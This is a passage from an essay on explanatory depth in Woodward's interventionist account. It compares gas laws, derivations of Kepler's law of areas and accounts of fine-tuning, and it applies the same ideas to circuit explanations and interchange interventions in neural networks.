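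Whether a and b count as variables affects how the van der Waals equation compares with Span and Wagner's formula. That formula covers liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide up to 1100 K and 8,000 bar, far beyond the limits of the van der Waals equation, and is much more accurate. Judged by the range of volumes and temperatures alone, it gives the deepest explanation of the three. This result is uncomfortable because its coefficients were fitted to data, and none of them represents the size of a molecule or the strength of an attraction. Anyone who finds the van der Waals equation more illuminating can defend that judgment within Hitchcock and Woodward's account only by treating a and b as variables, which makes each formula deeper than the other in one respect.

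### Where the ideal gas law is more accurate

Woodward claims that the van der Waals equation holds under every change that the ideal gas law does, and under some others. The measurements do not fully support this.

The problem is easiest to see near V = b. As the volume shrinks towards 0.0427 litres, V − b approaches zero and the van der Waals pressure grows without limit. Real carbon dioxide at 320 K has a pressure of a little over 700 bar at that volume, and at 6,000 bar it occupies about 0.031 litres, where the equation gives a negative pressure. As the volume shrinks, the real pressure also rises from far below the ideal value to above it, and the two are equal near 0.044 litres, at about 607 bar. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the ideal gas law therefore holds again from about 0.0443 to 0.0434 litres, within a region where the van der Waals equation is badly wrong.

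This agreement resembles that of the doctored version of Galileo's law. Compressing the gas by 1 per cent from 0.044 litres raises the real pressure by more than 35 bar, but the ideal gas law gives a rise of 6 bar. Warming the gas by 10 degrees adds about 90 bar, but the ideal gas law gives 19 bar. Because the ideal gas law is wrong about even small changes, it cannot explain the pressure of a sample at this volume.

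The case is less clear when the actual sample is in 25 litres and someone asks what its pressure would be at 0.044 litres. The ideal gas law gives the right answer. Hitchcock and Woodward's neighbourhood requirement does not exclude the isolated stretch of volumes around 0.044 litres from the law's range, because it concerns only values close to the actual ones. The natural remedy is to require a law to get small changes approximately right everywhere in its range, which would exclude that stretch. This seems the better policy, since the law is right there only because its error changes sign.

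At higher temperatures, the exceptions are harder to dismiss. Span and Wagner plot what they call the classical ideal curve, which joins all the states in which PV/RT equals 1, as it does for an ideal gas. At 600 K, the crossing occurs at roughly 330 bar, and the ideal gas law is fairly accurate all the way there from low pressures:

| Volume at 600 K | Measured | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
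|---|---|---|---|
| 0.489 L | 100 bar | 102 bar | 96 bar |
| 0.165 L | 300 bar | 303 bar | 274 bar |
| 0.127 L | 400 bar | 392 bar | 365 bar |
| 0.106 L | 500 bar | 470 bar | 464 bar |

With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the ideal gas law holds at all volumes down to about 0.11 litres, while the van der Waals equation fails between about 0.34 and 0.09 litres. Heating a gas to 600 K is a legitimate intervention on a variable in both laws, so the ideal gas law holds under some changes that the van der Waals equation does not, and neither law's range of invariance contains the other's.

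The ideal gas law predicts the pressure well at 600 K partly because it omits two effects that nearly cancel, since attraction between molecules lowers the pressure by about as much as their size raises it. When a mole in 0.165 litres warms from 600 K to 625 K, the real pressure rises by 18 bar. The van der Waals equation gives a rise of 17 bar and the ideal gas law 13, so the ideal gas law is worse at predicting the effect of heating, even though it is better at predicting the pressure. It is slightly better at predicting the effect of compression. Reducing the volume by 10 per cent adds about 37 bar in reality, 34 by the ideal gas law and 32 by the van der Waals equation. Judging the laws by changes in pressure instead of pressures therefore weakens the case for the ideal gas law at 600 K, but does not restore the subset relation.

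### Condensation

Woodward adds that the van der Waals equation can explain phenomena connected with phase transitions, where the ideal gas law breaks down. For example, compressing a mole of carbon dioxide held at 280 K raises its pressure to 41.6 bar at about 0.36 litres, where liquid starts to form. The pressure then stays constant until all the vapour has condensed, at about 0.050 litres, and rises again with further compression.

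According to the ideal gas law, the pressure would rise smoothly to 467 bar over the same compression, and no liquid would ever form. The van der Waals equation gives a stranger curve:

| Volume at 280 K | Measured | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 L | 41.6 bar | 45.3 bar |
| 0.185 L | 41.6 bar | 57.2 bar |
| 0.12 L | 41.6 bar | 48.4 bar |
| 0.096 L | 41.6 bar | 41.8 bar |
| 0.08 L | 41.6 bar | 55.4 bar |

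Between 0.185 and 0.096 litres, the equation implies that squeezing the gas lowers its pressure. No uniform substance could remain in such a state, because the slightest compression would weaken its resistance to further compression. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed replacing this part of the curve with a horizontal line, which represents liquid and vapour existing side by side. He placed the line so that the areas enclosed between it and the curve are equal above and below the line. The equal areas guarantee that liquid and vapour have the same free energy, which is necessary for them to be in equilibrium.

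At 280 K, Maxwell's construction puts the line at about 53 bar, from 0.265 litres for the vapour to 0.081 litres for the liquid. The equation now has the right kind of behaviour, but the pressure is 27 per cent too high and the liquid's volume is over 60 per cent too large. Maxwell's construction comes from thermodynamics, not from the van der Waals equation, and Span and Wagner imposed the same condition when they fitted their far more accurate formula. The explanation of condensation therefore depends on two generalizations, and the van der Waals equation is the less reliable of the two.

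The equation is better at predicting when a gas can condense at all. The dip in its curve shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at 8a/(27Rb), which for carbon dioxide is 303.8 K. Above this critical temperature, compression never produces a separate liquid. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the measured critical temperature as 304.13 K. Close agreement is expected, because a and b are usually chosen to match the measured critical temperature and pressure. The critical volume is a fairer test. The equation predicts 3b, or 0.128 litres, but the measured value is 0.094 litres.

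The range of the van der Waals equation thus depends heavily on how we describe the outcome. If the explanandum variable is the pressure at 280 K, most of the volumes in the table fall outside that range. But the equation and Maxwell's rule together correctly predict whether the gas would condense when compressed, at both 280 K and 320 K, and show that cooling the gas makes the difference. The ideal gas law cannot explain condensation, however much error we tolerate, because it gives the same answer at every temperature.

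### How much depends on the tolerance

The choice of 5 per cent was arbitrary. The following table shows how far one can compress a mole of carbon dioxide, starting from a large volume, before each law first exceeds a given error:

| Tolerance | Ideal gas law, 320 K | Van der Waals, 320 K | Ideal gas law, 600 K | Van der Waals, 600 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10.5 L | 0.84 L | 1.2 L | 1.7 L |
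| 5 per cent | 2.1 L | 0.095 L | 0.11 L | 0.34 L |
| 10 per cent | 1.1 L | 0.09 L | 0.095 L | 0.073 L |

At 320 K, the van der Waals equation stays within the tolerated error down to volumes more than ten times smaller than the ideal gas law does, whichever tolerance one picks. It therefore counts as the deeper explanation of the pressure at this temperature, provided that one ignores the accidental agreement near 0.044 litres. At 600 K, the ranking depends only on the tolerance. The ideal gas law holds down to smaller volumes if one tolerates errors of 1 or 5 per cent, and the van der Waals equation does if one tolerates 10 per cent.

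A strict tolerance can also split a range into separate intervals. At 320 K, as the volume decreases, the van der Waals equation's error first exceeds 1 per cent at 0.84 litres, but it is within 1 per cent again between about 0.25 and 0.17 litres, and once more close to 0.1 litres. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, these gaps disappear.

The tolerance for error also affects whether the ideal gas law explains anything. In a 25-litre container at 320 K, the law is wrong by 0.4 per cent. For someone who tolerates an error of only 0.1 per cent, the law does not hold under those or similar conditions, so it does not meet Hitchcock and Woodward's minimum requirement for an explanation. The van der Waals equation meets that requirement because its error is 0.04 per cent.

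## Objections from irrelevant detail and from abstraction

The comparison of the gas laws assumed that an explanation improves whenever it lets us answer more what-if questions about the outcome. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, argues against this assumption on the grounds that a generalization can gain range by including facts irrelevant to the outcome, which make the explanation worse.

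### Two derivations of the law of areas

Imbert's example is Kepler's second law, or law of areas. As a planet moves, the line joining it to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In early January, the Earth is 147.1 million kilometres from the sun and moves at 30.29 kilometres per second. In early July, it is 152.1 million kilometres away and moves at 29.29 kilometres per second. At both times, the line sweeps out about 2.23 billion square kilometres every second.

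One way to derive the law is from the general angular momentum theorem, which holds for any collection of bodies in Newtonian physics. The theorem states that the total angular momentum about an axis changes at a rate equal to the external torque about that axis. Let w be the area that the line sweeps per second. A planet of mass m then has angular momentum 2mw about the sun. If the planet is at distance r, a force on it exerts a torque of rF, where F is the part of the force at right angles to the line. It follows that

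> rate of change of w = rF / 2m

The sun's pull acts along the line, so F is zero and w stays constant.

The other derivation, which Newton put in geometrical form, needs less physics. Place the sun at the point (0, 0), and let a planet move from (10, −3) to (10, 0) in one unit of time. With no force on it, the planet would reach (10, 3) after another unit. In each step the line sweeps a triangle with an area of 15. Now replace the sun's continuous pull with a single tug at (10, 0), which shifts the planet's next position:

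| Shift due to the tug | Next position | Area swept |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 3) | 15 |
| 1 towards the sun | (9, 3) | 15 |
| 4 towards the sun | (6, 3) | 15 |
| 1 towards the sun and 1 forwards | (9, 4) | 20 |

The base of the second triangle is the line from the sun to (10, 0). A tug along that line doesn't change the triangle's height, so the area stays the same however strong the tug is. Making the steps shorter and shorter gives a smooth orbit. This derivation assumes that a force changes a planet's momentum in the direction of the force, but it doesn't assume how large the change is.

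We can use the first derivation to answer some what-if questions that the second leaves open. If a giant rocket engine pushed the planet forwards, the formula would give the rate at which w increased, and doubling the push would double that rate. From the second derivation we could tell only that the areas would no longer be equal. The theorem also covers systems with more bodies. But the second derivation shows that the law of areas would still hold under some changes to the laws of motion, for example if acceleration were proportional to the square of the force. The first derivation assumes Newton's second law in full, so we cannot use it for such a world.

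Neither range contains the other, so Hitchcock and Woodward's account doesn't rank the two derivations. Imbert thinks the second is plainly better, because an explanation should contain only information relevant to what it explains. He traces the problem to the requirement that an explanation cover other values of the explanandum variable. How much a force changes a planet's momentum matters to how fast w would increase under a sideways push, but not to why w is in fact constant.

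He proposes to measure an explanation's depth by its domain of *strict invariance*, the circumstances in which it shows that the outcome would have stayed the same. If the outcome follows from certain premises, it occurs wherever those premises are true, so removing an irrelevant premise widens the domain. Answering a wider range of what-if questions usually requires adding information, so increasing depth on one measure tends to reduce it on the other.

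Imbert allows that scientists may sometimes prefer a less lean explanation, depending on their purpose. To control a car's trajectory, for example, they need a formula that covers many different trajectories. But someone hoping to see a green flash, a green spot that sometimes appears above the sun just after sunset, needs to know how much the conditions can vary without preventing the flash. He thinks that Hitchcock and Woodward's measure suits the first purpose, but that only the second concerns how well something explains.

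### What the two derivations explain

Part of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity about the explanandum variable, Y. If Y is the rate of change of w, its actual value is zero, but it could have been any other number, and only the first derivation lets us calculate what it would have been. Suppose instead that Y has just two values, "w is constant" and "w is not constant". How fast w would have increased then makes no difference to Y, so the first derivation loses its advantage. The second still gives the right answer about the rocket engine, since the last row of the table shows that a forward tug changes the area. If we also count worlds with other laws of motion, the second derivation's range contains the first's, so Hitchcock and Woodward's account ranks the second higher, as Imbert does.

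We probably shouldn't count those worlds, because an intervention changes a planet or the forces on it, not the laws of motion. If we leave them out, the two derivations answer the same questions about whether w is constant, so the account treats them as equally deep. Imbert would still prefer the second derivation. Hitchcock and Woodward give no credit for irrelevant additions, such as a gas law joined to Galileo's law, but they don't count them against an explanation either. Imbert has therefore found something their measure ignores, though one could call it a virtue separate from depth, as they do with accuracy.

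The first derivation also contains less irrelevant detail than it seems to. A force that points at the sun exerts no torque, however strong it is, so this derivation too shows that the strength of the sun's pull makes no difference. But it doesn't show that the law of areas is independent of how much acceleration a given force produces.

Strict invariance also has a problem. Suppose we explain the law of areas by saying that the planet's angular momentum is constant. This premise is weaker than the premises about forces, because it could be true even in a world where forces did not act in their own direction, so it should give a deeper explanation by Imbert's measure. But the angular momentum is 2mw, so for a planet of constant mass the premise is little more than a restatement of the law of areas. Imbert acknowledges that if his measure were the only criterion, the best explanation of any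 fact would be the fact itself. He needs another test of which premises explain anything, and an obvious candidate is the ability to answer at least some what-if questions.

### Fine-tuning

In *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, Feraz Azhar and Abraham Loeb also connect depth with what could have been different without changing the outcome, and they argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's account misses this. A model is finely tuned if it fits the observations only when some parameter has almost exactly the right value. Physicists tend to be suspicious of such models, even when they fit well.

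For each parameter, Azhar and Loeb compare two lengths. R is the length of the whole range of values that the parameter could have had. r is the length of the range around its actual value within which the observed quantities would not change significantly. The degree of fine-tuning G and the depth D are

> G = log₁₀(R / r)
>
> D = 1 / [(1 + G1)(1 + G2) ... (1 + Gn)]

where G1 to Gn are the degrees of fine-tuning for the n parameters. If a model's only parameter could lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and a stretch of length 0.1 gives the observed result, then G is 2 and D is one third. If every value gives the observed result, G is 0 and D is 1, the maximum.

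They apply this to the flatness of the universe. Ω is the density of the universe divided by the density at which space would be exactly flat. Measurements put today's Ω within about 0.003 of 1. In the big-bang model of the early 1970s, any departure from 1 grows as the universe expands, so Ω must have been within roughly 10⁻⁵² of 1 at 10⁻³⁴ seconds after the beginning. If Ω could have been anything from 0 to 10 then, G is about 53 and D is about 0.02.

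The theory of cosmic inflation adds a brief period of accelerated expansion, which shrinks departures from 1. Cosmologists measure the period's length in e-folds, each of which stretches space by a factor of about 2.72. With more than about 60 e-folds, almost any initial density leads to the flatness we observe, and D is close to 1. This agrees with the common view that inflation gives the deeper explanation.

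Hitchcock and Woodward can reach the same ranking in a different way, because the theory of inflation shows how today's flatness depends on the length of inflation, a variable that the older model lacks. According to Azhar and Loeb's equations, a universe that started with half the density needed for flatness would now have an Ω within about a hundred-billionth of 1 if inflation lasted 70 e-folds, but would be nowhere near flat if it lasted only 50.

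In other cases the two measures conflict. Other things being equal, adding a parameter can never increase D, but adding a variable can deepen an explanation on Hitchcock and Woodward's account. Newton's formula for the time of a fall includes the Earth's mass and radius, and the time is sensitive to both. If we allowed all the parameters comparable ranges, Newton's formula would therefore probably get a lower D than Galileo's law. Azhar and Loeb do not endorse this result, since they leave for future work any comparison between a theory and one it reduces to in some limit.

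Their formula would also give the highest possible depth to the explanation that Mr. Jones fails to get pregnant because he takes birth control pills, since he would not get pregnant however many he took. Azhar and Loeb would exclude this case because they count only parameters that play an important role in the model, so we have to decide what is relevant before we can use the formula. D then measures how easily the outcome could have failed to occur, whereas range of invariance concerns how much we can work out about what would have happened instead. There seems to be no reason to expect one number to measure both.

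### The molecule-by-molecule explanation

A separate objection is that the account always favours fundamental physics. Suppose a mole of gas at 300 K fills a 25-litre cylinder, and someone pulls back the piston until the gas fills 50 litres, while a heater keeps the temperature constant. The ideal gas law explains why the pressure falls from 1.00 to 0.50 bar. In principle, we could instead start from the position and momentum of every molecule, follow their collisions, and add up the momentum they transfer to the walls. Woodward used a similar example in his 2003 book, and argued that the molecular explanation doesn't provide the conditions under which the pressure would have been different. Weslake replies that it does, because we can apply the same laws to other initial positions and momenta. He assumes that the fundamental laws hold under every physically possible change, so no other generalization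 can have a wider range. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, adds that we can use an account of a system's inner workings to say what would happen if the higher-level relation broke down.

Many philosophers believe that biology or economics can sometimes explain an event better than physics could. To allow for this, Weslake proposes another dimension of depth, which he calls abstraction: the range of possible situations to which a whole explanation applies. The explanation by the gas law applies to infinitely many arrangements of molecules, while the molecular explanation applies to only one. He says he is criticizing only the idea that invariance is all there is to depth. Hitchcock and Woodward do not claim this, and Woodward's book denies it.

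### Proportionality

Woodward had by then begun to develop a different supplement. In a 2010 paper on causation in biology, he argued that a good explanation cites a cause that is *proportional* to its effect, an idea he took from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being red seems to explain the peck better than its being scarlet does.

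Woodward's 2010 principle had two parts. A description of the cause should give accurate information about when the effect would and would not occur, and it should not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. A description that contrasts scarlet with every other colour fails the first part, because it wrongly implies that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson target. A complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, passes the first part but fails the second. The second part adds to the 2003 account because it counts against detail that does not reduce the range of invariance. It might also have favoured the gas law over the molecular explanation, which distinguishes between countless arrangements of molecules that produce the same pressure.

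Franklin-Hall found a way around the principle. Suppose the cause variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the variable satisfies both parts of the principle, although it leaves out all the other colours. Requiring the variable to cover every possibility creates a different problem. If the pigeon would also have pecked when someone tickled or fed it, the best explanation would then seem to be that the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone fed it. No scientist would prefer this explanation, because it hardly tells us what happened.

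Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts the objection about cyan and revises the proportionality principle. The revised principle says that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully shows what the effect depends on. It does not penalize irrelevant distinctions. One reason comes from an example by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which X = 3 and X = 22 both produce Y = 6. It would be odd to fault an explanation of Y = 6 for citing the actual value of X. The complete list of shades is therefore just as good as "red". This makes proportionality little more than the 2003 standard applied to the choice of variables.

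Woodward deals with tickling and feeding by giving each cause its own variable. A blindfold would stop the pigeon responding to colours but not to tickling. We can represent this difference with separate variables for colour and tickling, but not with one merged variable. Separate variables therefore let us answer more what-if questions, so this reply also relies on range.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a different reply, about explaining a single peck. We can infer everything from "the target was red rather than some other colour" that we can infer from "the target was scarlet rather than cyan", and more. But we cannot infer from "the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone fed it" that changing the colour alone would have prevented the peck, because this explanation does not rule out that someone tickled the pigeon. Blanchard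 therefore holds that covering more possibilities improves an explanation only if they are alternatives to the ones it already covers, as crimson is to scarlet. Covering independent causes, such as tickling, does not necessarily improve it.

This principle avoids preferring the long explanation but doesn't rank "red" above it. To do so, Blanchard adds a specificity requirement. An explanation is worse if it suggests ways of preventing the outcome that would not have worked, such as stopping a tickling that never took place. Suppose Suzy broke a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. The best explanation cites a speed above 3. "Exactly 3.8" is too detailed, while "above 3, or a bomb went off nearby" wrongly suggests that we might have saved the window by removing a bomb.

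Blanchard's first principle is close to the subset test, since the better explanation keeps all the correct information about interventions and adds some. The second, specificity, counts misleading suggestions against an explanation, which no measure of range does. Together the two principles explain why we prefer "red" both to "scarlet" and to the long list of causes. They don't show that the gas law is better than a molecular explanation that covers every possible arrangement of molecules. A penalty for irrelevant distinctions might have shown this, and Blanchard is not convinced that Woodward should have dropped it.

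### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward answers the objection about molecules with the notion of conditional irrelevance. Variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if they make a difference to it in general but make no further difference once interventions have fixed certain other variables. For example, if we fix the temperature and volume of a gas, almost any rearrangement of its molecules leaves the eventual pressure unchanged. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, like a single point on a line. We can therefore leave out the individual molecules and lose almost nothing. Woodward concludes only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the molecular one.

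How much detail an explanation can leave out depends on the outcome being explained. Physicists need quantum mechanics to explain the specific heats of gases, and Woodward thinks that many psychological explanations would improve if they included facts about the brain. *Autonomy generalised* develops his idea into an account on which a higher-level science can be partly autonomous, meaning that some lower-level details matter to its explanations and others don't.

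But conditional irrelevance doesn't show that the ideal gas law is as deep as the molecular explanation. The pressure of a mole of compressed carbon dioxide depends only on its volume and temperature, so the molecular details are irrelevant once we fix those, even where the ideal gas law is badly wrong. A complete molecular calculation would presumably give the right answer there, and would then have a wider range of invariance than the law. Conditional irrelevance implies only that some formula with the same variables could match that calculation, and Span and Wagner's formula comes much closer than the ideal gas law does.

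Woodward also argues that only explanations that someone can produce belong in the comparison. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped to create the theory that governs electrons. The explanation may have been derivable from that theory in principle, but nobody had it until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed what superconductivity depends on. Similarly, nobody can follow the collisions of 6 × 10²³ molecules. This reply excludes the molecular explanation from the comparison without showing that it would be shallower. It also means that better computers could change which explanation counts as the deepest available, even if nothing about the gas has changed.

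With these revisions, Woodward's view still treats depth as range, but it no longer implies that a higher-level explanation can be better than a complete lower-level one. A later paper, *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023), also measures explanatory power by the range of what-if questions an explanation can answer, though it acknowledges that explanatory power has other dimensions.

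Woodward rejects Weslake's alternative. Weslake counts it in favour of the gas law that the law would still hold if molecules obeyed Newtonian instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward imagines a world where little men push the molecules around so that the gas law holds. The law would hold in that world too, but this does not seem to make it a better explanation of the pressure in a real cylinder.

The same doubt applies to Imbert's worlds with other laws of motion, but his example doesn't need them. As long as the total force on a planet points at the sun, the size of the force is conditionally irrelevant to whether the areas are equal, so on Woodward's notion we can leave the size out. Woodward would say the explanation is no worse without it, whereas Imbert holds that it is better.

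## Variables, interventions and background conditions in a neural network

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record every quantity inside it, change any of them and run it again, whereas nobody can follow every molecule in a cylinder of gas. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only computing power limits such experiments. They also adopt Woodward's view that explaining something involves answering what-if questions about it. We can therefore ask under which interventions an explanation of a network's behaviour would still hold, just as we can for a law of falling bodies.

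### Activations, attention and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, which are the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It keeps a list of activations for each token so far, and every layer adds to these lists. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. A head gives a weight to each token up to the current one, and the weights add up to 1. It then passes on a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If it gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9, it passes on mostly information about that word.

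A circuit is a part of a network said to produce a given behaviour, usually a set of components and their connections. A circuit account adds a claim about what these parts compute. For example, many language models can continue a text of the form A B C D ... A B C with D. In the standard account, described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), some attention heads record the preceding token at each position. Other heads use these records to find the token that followed C the first time, and copy it.

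### An interchange intervention

Geiger and colleagues use a small network to show what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. A simplified version has four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1. It has to decide whether the pairs (x1, x2) and (x3, x4) are alike, in the sense that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. The first layer computes

> h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
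>
> h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

and the second layer computes

> k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

The output is k1 + k2, where 0 means "alike" and any greater value means "unlike". On one account of this network, h1 and h2 together represent whether the first pair is equal, h3 and h4 do the same for the second pair, and the second layer compares the results.

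An interchange intervention replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input. To test the account, we run the network on a source input and store h1 and h2. We then run it on a base input, put the stored values in place of its own h1 and h2, and let the second layer continue as usual:

| Run | Input | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, unlike |
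| Base | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, unlike |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, alike |

The account predicts the last result. The patched run combines an unequal first pair from the source with an unequal second pair from the base, so the pairs should count as alike, an output that neither original run gave.

The same experiment can refute an account. Suppose someone claims that h1 alone represents whether the first pair is unequal. If that were true, copying only h1 would change the output to 0, but the output stays at 1. Across all 64 combinations of the 16 base inputs and the four possible first pairs of a source, the claim predicts the output correctly in 42, or 66 per cent. Researchers call this percentage the interchange intervention accuracy, and it is 100 per cent for the correct account.

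Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. We match each variable of an algorithm to a part of the network, and each value of the variable to some activations of that part. The network implements the algorithm if intervening on a variable and intervening on the matching part of the network always lead to matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory. The match is often imperfect in practice, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an accuracy below 100 per cent measures how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

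### A circuit account in canonical form

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a good language model continues with "Juana". They test an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The order is ABBA if the second person named does the giving, as here, and ABAB if the first person does. In canonical form, the explanation is

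> X1 = Juana, X2 = Kristi, X3 = ABBA
>
> Y = X1 if X3 = ABBA, and Y = X2 if X3 = ABAB
>
> Therefore Y = Juana

Y is the name the model predicts, and the middle line is the function g. X3 is supposed to be a quantity inside the model, so the account must also specify which activations represent it. Replacing those activations with ones from an ABAB sentence is a testing intervention, because the account predicts that the answer will change to Kristi. Replacing them with activations from another ABBA sentence is not a testing intervention.

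A circuit alone doesn't provide a formula of this kind. It may show that removing certain heads would make the answer wrong, but not what the answer would be if they carried different information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a related distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. They define explanatory faithfulness relative to a set of inputs, so it already has a limited range.

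### Variables and background

Patching the activations for X3 changes a variable in the account, as does replacing "Juana" with another name throughout the prompt. Rewording the sentence, putting a page of text between its two halves, disabling heads outside the circuit, or training the model further changes only background conditions. Any of these would change a variable if the account included a term for it, such as the number of tokens between the names.

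Further training resembles replacing a working part of Haavelmo's car. The account of Juana and Kristi already depends on training. Sutter and colleagues found that the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

To check a circuit, researchers usually disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. This tests invariance under one drastic change in the background. As with the coins in Clinton's pocket, an account can survive such a change without explaining anything, so researchers also have to change its variables.

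Patching can satisfy Woodward's definition of an intervention almost perfectly. It sets the activations regardless of what the earlier layers computed, and the experimenter's choice of a source affects the output only through them. The difficult condition is M4, which requires the other causes of Y to stay as they were. If we copied all four activations h1 to h4 in the toy network, we would change the information about both pairs and get the source's output. Similarly, the activations that represent the order of names in a language model may carry information about the names themselves.

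### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

Whether the plant equation held could depend on how the water reached the plant, and a circuit account can be sensitive to method in the same way. Besides swapping in activations from another input, researchers often set them to zero or to their average over many inputs. For h1 and h2 in the toy network, the methods give these results:

| Method | h1, h2 | Output if second pair is equal | Output if second pair is unequal |
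|---|---|---|---|
| Swap from an equal pair | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap from an unequal pair | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set to average | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting the activations to zero here has the same effect as making the first pair equal, rather than removing the information about that pair. Averaging the activations gives values that no input produces, and the network then outputs "unlike" whatever the second pair is. The account assigns no value of its variable to the averaged activations, so it makes no prediction that this result could contradict.

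As Geiger and colleagues note, an interchange intervention uses only values that some input produces. It can still combine them in ways that no input does. When we tested the claim about h1 alone, some interventions set h1 to 1 in a run where h2 was also 1. No input can produce this combination, because x1 would have to be both greater and less than x2. The output is still "unlike" if the second pair is equal, as it would be for any unequal first pair, but if the second pair is unequal, the output should be "alike" and isn't.

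*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many methods of intervention often push activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes misleading. An intervention can produce the predicted output through a pathway that plays no part in processing ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting such cases, using models with added pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts.

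These activations raise the question of importance that Woodward discussed for economics. If we want to know how a model processes ordinary text, an account's failure at activations that no text produces matters as little as the plant equation's failure at 1000°C. Success at such activations should not count in the account's favour either. But someone who plans to control a model by setting its activations artificially has reason to include them when judging an account.

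### Guarantees over a neighbourhood

If researchers check a circuit only on a sample of inputs, it may be right there and wrong in between, like the doctored version of Galileo's law. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably satisfy

> |C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of a sampled input

where N(z) is the output of the whole network, C(z) is the output of the circuit with the rest of the network held fixed, and δ is the tolerated error. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, and use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

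On four image datasets, only between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling met this condition. All the certified circuits met it, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, certified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for sampled ones, but took ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the rest of the network. They hold the circuit's input fixed and let the other components take any activations that inputs in a given region could produce. Of the circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their average, between a third and just under two thirds passed this test.

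The first guarantee resembles Hitchcock and Woodward's neighbourhood requirement, except that ε is a fixed distance and the test compares outputs rather than changes in output. The second concerns background conditions, so it corresponds to the sixth way of being more invariant. Both kinds of proof are feasible only for small networks at present. A text also has no obvious neighbourhood, because no word is a tiny distance from "Kristi", although one can make arbitrarily small changes to the activations for "Kristi".

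### Circuits from different examples

Researchers find a circuit by running a network on a set of examples. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ask whether the circuit also works on other examples of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter while keeping the rule that determines the answer. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models and tested it on the other variants. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit behaves like the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component disabled.

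In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants they compared, each circuit worked on the other's examples. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. We can read these results as applications of the subset test. When only one circuit transfers, it covers both variants while the other covers only its own, so its range is wider on these examples. When neither transfers, the test doesn't rank them.

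The largest differences came from a task in which the model retrieves an item from a list of pairs. In one model, a circuit found using questions about the first pair scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The pair's position is a background condition of this circuit, and a deeper account would presumably make it a variable.

Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit can work on many examples without representing a single mechanism. They mixed addition problems with retrieval questions and searched for one circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on retrieval, although the circuits found for each task alone scored close to zero or below on the other. Ninety-eight per cent of its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. Like Galileo's law joined to a law about gases, the mixed circuit has wider scope but does not better explain how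 the model adds.

Some changes to the examples make much less difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the task of continuing A B C D ... A B C, with tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed control set. They searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits came from the search itself. Two circuits from the same condition shared on average only 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for two circuits from different conditions.

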